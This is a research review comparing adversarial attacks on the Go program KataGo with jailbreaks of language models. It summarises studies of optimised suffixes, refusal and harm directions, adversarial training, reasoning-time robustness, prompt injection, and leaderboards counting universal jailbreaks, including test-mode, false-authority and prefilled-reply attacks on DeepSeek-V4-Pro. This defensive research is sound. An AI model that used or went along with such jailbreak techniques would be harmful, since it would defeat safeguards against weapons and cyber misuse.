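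Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to strengthen the link between harm and refusal, so that the directions for both became active together on harmful requests and replies. The average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell to less than a quarter of its original level. The training also included examples of refusals, which may explain part of the drop, and the team did not test optimised suffixes.

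### Suffixes that carry a style of reply

None of this explains why a particular string attracts so much attention. It may work as an instruction that people cannot read. Inspired by Ilyas and colleagues' work on images, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *Unleashing the Unseen* whether a suffix made without any harmful material could still weaken refusal.

They had a model answer 1,000 harmless requests, either as poems or as numbered points. Next they searched for a suffix that would make a model answer any request in the chosen format. Finally, they added the suffix to 500 other harmless requests, to check that it produced the format, and to 520 harmful ones.

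| Model | Format | Harmless requests answered in that format | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Poem | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | Numbered points | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Numbered points | 88.6% | 88.3% |

Mistral's results are weak evidence on their own because the model refuses weakly anyway. On Llama-2, the two suffixes controlled the format equally well, but only the one for numbered points overcame refusal, so a strong formatting instruction is not enough. Numbered points may work because a helpful answer to many harmful requests would be a list of steps, so pushing the model towards that format also pushes it towards complying.

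Fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. Llama-2 answered 80.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless answers written as numbered points, compared with 20.2% after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless answers and 14.2% after fine-tuning on poems. These tests used no suffix, so the connection between the format and compliance must lie in the model.

In a reverse experiment, Zhao, Li and colleagues built suffixes from harmful requests and answers, then added them to harmless requests to see whether the replies shared any features. One suffix made Llama-2 answer in bullet points 78.6% of the time, and it also overcame refusal on 77.8% of harmful requests. Others led to repetitive replies or replies that resembled simple computer programs. But many suffixes had no visible effect on style, and several of the clearest examples used adjusted numbers in place of real tokens.

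### How models read gibberish

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) studied unreadable text outside the context of jailbreaks. They searched for gibberish prompts that make a model produce a chosen passage. For some models, these prompts made the passage more likely than natural prompts did. Harmful passages were no harder to obtain than harmless ones, which they attribute to a lack of safety training on such unusual inputs.

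Inside the models, the gibberish prompts clustered separately from natural prompts, whereas in the earlier work on GPT-2 such strings lay close to ordinary text with a similar meaning. If this separation is typical of chat models, an unreadable prompt is not just another way of writing an ordinary instruction, even when it has the same effect.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested how much meaning such strings can carry. They started with a normal sentence, shuffled its words and inserted special characters. A search similar to GCG then replaced tokens to make two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as likely as possible to reconstruct the original sentence. They gave the resulting strings to five other models and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of questions was about invented people and companies, so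 the models could not answer from memory, and the other was 100 easy maths problems.

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| After the search | 80% | 54% |

The strings carry information that models outside the search can use. GPT-4o, for example, answered 88% of the questions about invented facts. But the strings also contain many words from the original sentences. When Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time, the original words affected the model's activations most, so the models seem to identify the keywords and infer how they fit together. People can do some of this too. Performance was much worse when the search could not use the original words.

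In another experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 requests rewritten in this way, paired with normal answers. Llama-3 8B then scored 54.7% on a set of standard tests, compared with 55.7% after training on readable requests and 51.6% after training with no requests. The result resembles the image experiments in which networks learned from patterns invisible to people, but most of the model's score did not depend on the text of the requests.

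### What the findings say about the three readings

Token order gives a strong reason to think that suffixes bypass the model's concept of harm. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a suffix cannot change the activations at the request before it, including anything they represent about harm. The suffix can affect only how later tokens use that information. Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that refusal usually returns when the template tokens can no longer attend to the suffix.

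Arditi and colleagues contrast their finding that a suffix suppresses the refusal direction with an earlier experiment in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harm. Both results can be right if harm and refusal are separate signals.

The idea that a model has only an approximate concept of harm fits some other jailbreaks better than it fits suffixes. Llama 3.1 8B showed little sign of recognizing harm in requests disguised as code, although a programmer could understand them. Its representation of harm may depend partly on how requests are usually worded. A suffix does not change the wording of the request, so it does not test this weakness.

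The case for a non-human feature is weaker. People understand bullet points, repetition and fiction even when they can't read the string that produces them, so perhaps only the encoding is foreign to them. But many suffixes have no visible message, and Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much information a suffix delivers but not what that information is. No study here trained a new model on jailbreak suffixes alone to see whether it would learn anything true about ordinary language. The equivalent experiment was the most convincing part of the evidence for images.

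These conclusions are based on small models. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but none of these teams measured the effect of an optimised suffix in a model larger than the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Nearly all the suffixes they inspected came from GCG. A different search method could find strings that weaken refusal without dominating attention, and an analysis of GCG suffixes would not reveal them.

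## Whether training against attacks removes the weakness

Retraining a program on an attack gives evidence about what it has learned. If KataGo learned from examples what makes a ring of stones safe, it should also handle rings that look different from those examples. If it learned only which of those rings were in danger, an attacker could win again by building another kind. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, in which the attacker searches again for a way to beat the retrained program.

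### How KataGo trained on rings

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its self-play games from positions that already contain a cyclic group. KataGo plays both sides to the end, and the network learns from the result in the usual way. At first, 0.08% of games started this way, from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other cyclic groups that KataGo misjudged. Two months after this training began, Wu wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving.

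After KataGo began adversarial training, the original adversary soon lost most of its games. *Early adversarial training*, a page of results from the team that built the adversary, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it without searching. The network from before adversarial training had lost every such game. The team then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

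In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. Their first cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The stones inside its rings nearly always had the same shape, which made the team suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit. KataGo's developers added positions from these games to the training in February 2024, and the same adversary won only 3% of its games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. It built larger, oblong rings and won most of its games.

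| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Win rate of the cyclic adversary trained against it, 4,096 visits | Same adversary, more visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% (10 million) |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536) |

Each of the last three rows has a different adversary, so the rise across them does not mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat. The large-ring adversary was a better attacker than the one before it. It won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary that had trained on that network. It also took much less computation to train than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues started from the 2023 adversary and trained it for another 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day),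 while they estimate that the May 2024 network had taken 41,511. Including the training it inherited, the adversary's total was 9% of the network's.

People can still carry out these attacks by hand, though some are harder than the original. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the team's page of games, Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the fixed inner shape before beating the December network at 512 visits, because KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. In the game that Pelrine won, the last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off a string of stones attached to it, so the move looked like an ordinary attempt to win those stones. The large ring was easier, and Pelrine won with it on the third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits.

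### The gift attack

To look for other kinds of weakness, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had started using rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. Its training took about 6% as much computing power as KataGo's network had needed.

The attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo has a single stone beside one of the adversary's dead groups. It needlessly adds a second stone next to the first, and the adversary captures both. Superko then stops KataGo from capturing the stone that took them, because that would recreate the position from before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, and the dead group becomes alive again.

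KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its inputs mark the moves that superko forbids. Wu found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's raw outputs in these positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves usually happen in a different order and the extra stone does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised from those games. This explanation resembles Wu's account of rings. In both, the network relies on something that holds in nearly every game, and an opponent can arrange the exception.

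Older networks also misjudged gift positions, so the training on rings did not cause the error, though it did not help either. A search can catch this mistake much more easily than a doomed ring, because the mistake becomes clear within two or three moves. Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but failed when it used 256 or 512 visits. After the developers added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network.

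### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could add a position to the training data only after somebody had found it. Tseng and colleagues automated both the search for attacks and the training against them, starting from the original adversary and the June 2022 network, which had never trained on rings. In each round they trained the network against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved network. The network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normal Go. This was far more adversarial training than KataGo's developers used.

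In every round, the network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating all the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries otherwise played terribly.

After nine rounds, the last adversary still beat the last network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training had used 26% as much computing power as the network's. All the adversaries captured rings, but the size and position of the ring and the group inside it changed from round to round. The last adversary tended to use a very small inner group. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences look subtle to people and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop.

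An outside attacker would not have followed the nine rounds, so the team also took the early adversary that had led to the gift attack and trained it directly against the final network. It used rings again, this time leaving many of its own stones one move from capture. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network. *Iterated adversarial training*, another of the team's pages, reports that its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits.

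The defence also made the program weaker overall. With both at 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final network, which was descended from it. In principle, a Go program could become harder to exploit without losing strength, since perfect play would be best for both.

### Three definitions of robustness

Researchers usually call an image classifier robust if no sufficiently small change to the pixels alters its answer. Go has no equivalent of a small change, so Tseng and colleagues propose three other definitions.

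A program is human-robust if it never makes a losing mistake that a person would have avoided. The definition uses an imaginary observer who knows everything and can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if there are decisions where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The improvement must be intentional because beginners often rush to capture stones that are already dead, which sometimes defuses a trap by accident, and they lose this protection when they learn to stop wasting moves. None of the defended programs meets the standard, even when the person is an amateur. To defeat a cyclic attack, the amateur only has to capture the group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

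Training-compute robustness measures how much an attack costs to develop. For a program π and a level p, it is

R(π, p) = the least computing power that can train an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games against π

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than π does. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because a cheaper way to train the adversary may exist. At p = 0.5 there is an obvious limit, the cost of training π itself, since an equally good program wins half its games. For the network that went through nine rounds, the last adversary lowers this limit to 26% of π's own cost at 4,096 visits.

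The third definition, inference-compute robustness, is more speculative. It is how quickly a program's results improve as it searches more, and the natural baseline is how quickly the program starts to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Each defended program needed a larger increase in search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat its copy. The gift attack and the new adversary from the nine-round experiment look much weaker by this measure, since a modest amount of search defeats both.

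The defended programs needed more search to be safe from some attacks and less from others, and none became human-robust. *Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on the undefended KataGo. Yet at low search, the nine rounds of training helped very little. The new adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, reaching that rate sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended network. The difference appeared at higher search, where the original adversary had improved quickly but the new one stopped improving.

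Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the network to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against enough attacks might protect a Go program completely, if researchers could find attacks faster. The alternative is a network that learns more from each attack, but they note that current training methods do not produce one.

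### How many kinds of ring there are

Wu, who commented on a draft of the work, doubts that it means much which ring a given adversary settles on. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing to capture a group outside it, and may even contain another ring. Just five such features with three possibilities each would make 3⁵ = 243 kinds of ring. An adversary gains nothing by exploring further once it finds a kind that works, so each new adversary probably reveals one or two errors out of a great many.

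This is a good explanation of why the patches keep failing, but it also implies that what the network has learned is limited. Ordinary races between groups are just as varied, and KataGo handles most of them well. Self-play covers those races thoroughly. People apply what they learn from them to rings with little trouble, but Wu's point is that too little of what the network learns carries over.

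Ring-shaped groups sometimes confuse people too. In an interview published by the Go website Go Magic in March 2026, Wu mentions the two-headed dragon, a looped group that seems to have only two false eyes but lives anyway. A common rule of thumb calls an eye false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, and that rule can fail in a loop. Players often find this puzzling until somebody explains it, and then most understand it quickly. KataGo gets no explanation and has to learn this from positions and results, so comparing it with a person who has had a lesson is a little unfair.

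The games do not quite establish Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. Training on rings changed how certain channels in KataGo's network respond to them, so the network may detect that a group is a ring and still evaluate its safety badly. The results fit an approximate concept that becomes more accurate with retraining. It now covers the rings in the training set and some similar ones, but still fails on others that a person would see as no different.

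The programs may also have seen too few attacks, with too little variety, during training. A few tenths of a percent of games is a small share, and although the nine rounds used a larger one, they involved only ten adversaries, each with a narrow repertoire. Nobody has tried a training set with thousands of different kinds of ring. Other methods might also work better than self-play with added attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, and building programs that keep learning while an attacker is probing them.

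### KataGo since 2024

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the weakness is still unsolved as a research problem. With enough training examples, he said, the network will handle most cases, but it will still fail on some large ring with the right combination of features. This is a developer's judgement about known positions, and it concerns typical rings more than the worst ones an attacker could find.

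KataGo's training site now lists more than 95 million training games and a new, much larger network that arrived in April 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has since released networks based on transformers. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to rings, so the new design is unlikely to remove the weakness by itself. No published study appears to have trained an adversary against any KataGo network later than that of May 2024, so the worst-case performance of the current networks is unknown.

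### Training language models on attacks

Refusal training already teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests. Adversarial training adds requests that come with an attack. In the text version, developers search for a suffix that makes the current model comply, then train the model to refuse the request with that suffix attached, and repeat. If x is a harmful request, s a suffix from the set S that the search can reach, and the loss measures how unlikely the model is to give the desired reply, the aim is to find weights that minimise

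E[ max over s in S of loss( refusal | x, s ) ] + E[ loss( helpful answer | harmless request ) ]

The first part requires the model to refuse under the worst suffix available. Without the second part, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Suppose a suffix lowers the chance of a refusal to 1%, a loss of 4.6. Training on that example may raise the chance to 90% and cut the loss to 0.1. But the formula uses the loss on the worst suffix in S, and another suffix may still bring the loss back to 4.6. Finding it requires another search like GCG, which runs the model a great many times for every example, and the old suffixes become less relevant each time the weights change. Developers can reduce the computation by keeping a pool of suffixes and improving them a little at each step, but they will still cover only a tiny part of S.

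The model may also learn to refuse any request that ends in gibberish. If every training example with such an ending calls for a refusal, this rule is easy to learn and requires no better grasp of harm. The model would then appear robust against GCG but remain vulnerable to a role-play jailbreak. Developers can check for this by adding similar strings to harmless requests and seeing whether the model refuses those too.

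The other version of adversarial training attacks the model's internal activations instead of its input text. The developers look for a change δ to the activations at one or more layers, smaller than some limit ε, that makes the model most likely to comply. They then train the model to refuse despite δ. Finding δ is much faster than searching for a suffix because activations, unlike tokens, can vary continuously.

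A suffix can affect the reply only through the activations, so a model that refused under every δ smaller than ε would resist every suffix whose effect stayed within that limit, including ones that nobody had found. The limit is hard to choose. If ε is too small, real suffixes can push the activations further than any change used in training. If it is too large, some changes will turn the internal state for a harmful request into the state for a harmless one, and the model can only learn to refuse both. In practice, training also uses the changes that a quick search finds, which may not be the worst ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this kind of training on Go programs, as a way to find attacks without playing out millions of games.

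### Testing the defended models

Developers can easily overrate a defence by testing it only against old attacks. If the May 2023 version of KataGo had faced only the original adversary, its 94.1% win rate without search would have suggested that the weakness was gone. The team found that the weakness remained by training the adversary again, after which it won 47% of its games.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied the same principle to language models. It examined defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or other material the model reads during a task. The paper found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass these defences. As in Go, a defence can stop the attacks its designers tried but fail against an attacker who takes the defence into account.

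A defence can also do well in testing only because the search for attacks was weak. Wang and Qi jailbroke Llama-2 far more often by changing what the search tried to optimise. *Claudini* showed that AI agents can now design better searches too, so a defence that held against one year's best attack may need testing again the next year.

The same caution applies to the changes that Ben-Tov et al. and Chua et al. made inside models. Weakening attention links, or tying the signals for harm and refusal together, targets the mechanism that jailbreaks exploit rather than a list of known attacks. But neither team tested its change against suffixes optimised for the changed model.

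### Where Go and language models differ

Go programs should be easier to defend than language models. The attacker can only make legal moves, and a program can be overly cautious as long as it still wins. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly for these reasons. A language model has to refuse some requests and answer others that differ by only a few words, so making it more cautious risks making it less useful.

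Retraining also provides better evidence about concepts in Go programs than in language models. Most of the attacks that succeeded after Go programs were retrained were rings, so researchers can describe what the programs had practised, what they then failed on, and how similar the two look to a person. When a new string of gibberish succeeds against a retrained language model, nobody can tell whether it is a variant of the old strings or a different kind of attack. The failure is equally consistent with an approximate concept, a bypassed concept and a non-human feature.

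Measurements inside the model could distinguish some of these cases. Researchers might train a model against one family of jailbreaks, attack it with another, and record the harm and refusal signals before and after training. If the model's concept of harm was sound and the attacks bypassed it, repairing the link between harm and refusal should help against both families. If the model had learned to recognize the first family by its appearance, the refusal signal would return for those jailbreaks but stay weak for the others.

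## Whether more capable models are more robust

By mid-2024, attackers had beaten Go programs protected by three different defences. Adam Gleave, who led that research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that if researchers could not solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they had little prospect of patching jailbreaks in ChatGPT in the near term.

The comparison could mislead in two ways. A Go program has to choose every move itself, whereas a company can add filters to a chatbot and ban users who attack it. Chatbots have also become far more capable since 2024, which might make them harder to fool. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. Davies, whose job at the UK government's AI Security Institute is to test models by attacking them, has not seen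 this happen.

### Size without extra defence

A small model may fail under attack simply because it is bad at the task, which makes it hard to compare models of very different sizes. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly used tasks that even tiny models can do, such as deciding whether an email is spam. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly without it. They tested two open model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with the Pythia models ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their main attack, GCG, built a separate ten-token suffix for each input.

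Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. When models judged whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

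Robustness did improve steadily with size in one test, where Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. Those models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it. Their adversarial training experiments support this, since larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness. The larger models still used more computation in total because each example takes more computation to process.

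Larger models also generalised further from this training. After training models against adversarial suffixes, the team moved the adversarial string to nine-tenths of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their robustness, much more than small ones did. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the beginning, so even the largest had not learned to ignore a meaningless string wherever it appeared.

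Howe and colleagues then compared what each side gains from more computing power. Let D be the amount that the defender spends on adversarial training, and A the amount that the attacker must then spend to succeed on 2% of inputs. In the spam task, A grew roughly as

A ∝ D^s

with s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. The attacker therefore gains when both sides increase their spending by the same factor. But larger models took more computation to attack after the same spending on defence. If that trend continued, a large enough model would eventually cost more to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation from small models and a single kind of defence.

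Models with similar attack success rates can also differ in how much computation an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% chance of success. Two versions of one model had similar success rates, but one took about 11 trillion more arithmetic operations to reach that point. Safety training by reinforcement learning also increased the computation needed, with the largest increases for disinformation and requests for expert advice.

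Size is a poor predictor of jailbreak robustness among chat models from different companies. *aiXamine* (2026) gives Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, a jailbreak robustness score of 98.8 out of 100. GPT-5 scores 90.2 and Gemini 3 scores 70.4, though both are almost certainly much larger. Qwen3.5 models with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters score within a point of the 9B model. Most of the gap between companies comes from PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, on which GPT-5 scores 75 and Gemini 3 scores 20.

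General ability predicts robustness only weakly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that more capable models can even be more vulnerable to some attacks in which the attacker retrains the model on harmful examples.

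### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. This extra computation is comparable to extra search in Go. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how it affects the robustness of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the adversarial attacks used.

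In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add one to the right answer or multiply the right answer by seven. One attack filled the section with worked examples that gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

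A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some computation just to follow a pattern such as multiplying by seven. With still more reasoning, it went back to solving the original problem. The attacker's success rate also fell towards zero in most tests with hostile instructions planted in a web page.

Longer reasoning had mixed results against harmful requests. The models became steadily more robust to 35 known jailbreaks as they reasoned for longer. But when another language model could rewrite each request up to 25 times, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. It often removed the signs of bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the resulting answers did not break OpenAI's rules, so the grader was too strict.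 If so, longer reasoning helps a model apply clear rules but cannot settle when an unclear rule should apply.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the team reused attacks that had worked at one setting, they succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest. Each setting's average came from only 20 successful attacks, so the overall trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

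Later studies found the same benefit in other models, along with some limits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found it in smaller open models when the attacker could not access the intermediate reasoning steps, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine leading reasoning models against attacks over several turns of conversation. Most did much better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

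*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain the effect. The paper proposes that reasoning helps a model combine what it learned in training, so it helps most when an attacked input resembles the training data. If this is right, reasoning can make an existing defence more effective but cannot replace it.

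*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) illustrates how much a dedicated defence can add to the robustness of small reasoning models. The defence trains a model to keep its internal activations on an attacked request close to those on the plain request. The experiment used two sets of attacks, one from fixed templates and one from an attacker trained with reinforcement learning.

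| Model | Fixed attacks, before the defence | Trained attacker, before the defence | Trained attacker, after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 14% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 0% |

All four models could reason, but the trained attacker still broke them nearly every time until they had the extra training. GPT-OSS-20B would have looked fairly safe if the researchers had tried only fixed attacks. The two Qwen3 models were equally weak before the extra training, but the larger one gained more from it. Howe and colleagues' results would suggest this pattern, although one pair of models is limited evidence.

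### How hard deployed models are to break

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests to a single model. When it published its trends report in December 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested.

The time experts needed to break some systems had risen sharply. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. Experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. Davies calls expert time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and a novice would probably need far longer.

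Some newer models remain easy to break. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open model, in *Security Stress Test*. (Pelrine is the Go player who beat KataGo by hand.) The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers pretended that the model was in an unrestricted test mode in one attack, claimed special authorisation in another, and wrote a permissive opening into the model's reply in the third.

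The test-mode attack took about 15 minutes to set up. Someone had published it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without changes.

FAR AI, the organisation that Gleave runs, compared closed models from four companies in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These included fictional settings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. The team combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

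They tried each attack on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the full set in at least one area.

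| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. In a sample that people checked, the automatic judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes. Differences in reasoning time cannot explain the gap between the models. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning settings, while the team screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting.

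The dollar figure estimates what an attacker who already had FAR AI's tools would pay for access to the model:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried × attempts per attack

The measure leaves out the attacker's time and the work of building the tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) stresses that it reflects difficulty and is not a market price.

For the two models that resisted every attack, the figure is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. An attacker would expect to try at least 333 before finding one that works. The limit applies only to attacks built from the same blocks, so a different kind of attack could take much less effort. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target, including GCG, because running those searches thousands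 of times would have cost too much.

Some adaptive attacks succeed against Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using another language model as the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models judged the reply harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
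|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which revises requests after each failure | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The low rates for fixed disguises agree with FAR AI's results. The TAP results do not contradict FAR AI's, because Franco's attacker could write a new jailbreak for each request, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work unchanged on most requests in an area. Franco's requests also covered many other subjects, such as fraud and misinformation, where companies may use weaker safeguards than they do for weapons.

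Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall. This may be partly because Franco attacked it with a newer model than was used against the other two. Even so, the results don't support the idea that each release is more robust than the last.

Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in breaking AI models, reports how often a single attempt succeeds. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rates for models released in November 2026 are low:

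| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 100 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much harder than others, and a company may block an account after repeated attacks. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in late November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

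### Why these tests say little about concepts

None of these figures isolates what the language model has learned, because a company's system may include refusal training, a classifier that reads the request, another that reads the answer, and monitoring of accounts. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. When an attack on such a system fails, the model may have recognised the harm and refused, or a classifier may have stopped a model that would otherwise have complied.

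In Franco's data, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the TAP attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among the requests that got a reply, the attack succeeded almost equally often, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came from attempts that got no reply, and an outsider cannot tell what stopped them. Against a single persuasive rewording, Fable 5 kept its advantage even when it replied.

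Successful attacks also reveal little about whether models respond to patterns that people cannot perceive, because nearly all of them use plain language, invented roles or standard codes, which people can understand. Optimised suffixes would test this better, but the leaderboard excluded them.

Timm and colleagues asked the models whether the requests were harmful. In chemistry and explosives, every model judged nearly every request harmful and refused it when there was no attack. The models gave these verdicts on the plain requests and may not have recognised the same requests inside a fictional document or a code, so the verdicts don't show that the jailbreaks bypassed a sound concept of harm. Testing this would require measuring the harm signal during the attack, as researchers have done in small open models.

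### What capability and defence each contribute

Greater capability makes a model more robust mainly when the model has a defence. More capable models learn more from each attacked example, and those that can reason for longer apply clear rules more consistently. Without a defence, the gain in robustness is small and unreliable.

A successful jailbreak is also more dangerous in a more capable model, because the model loses less of its ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken, and Timm and colleagues cite research finding that the loss disappears as models improve.

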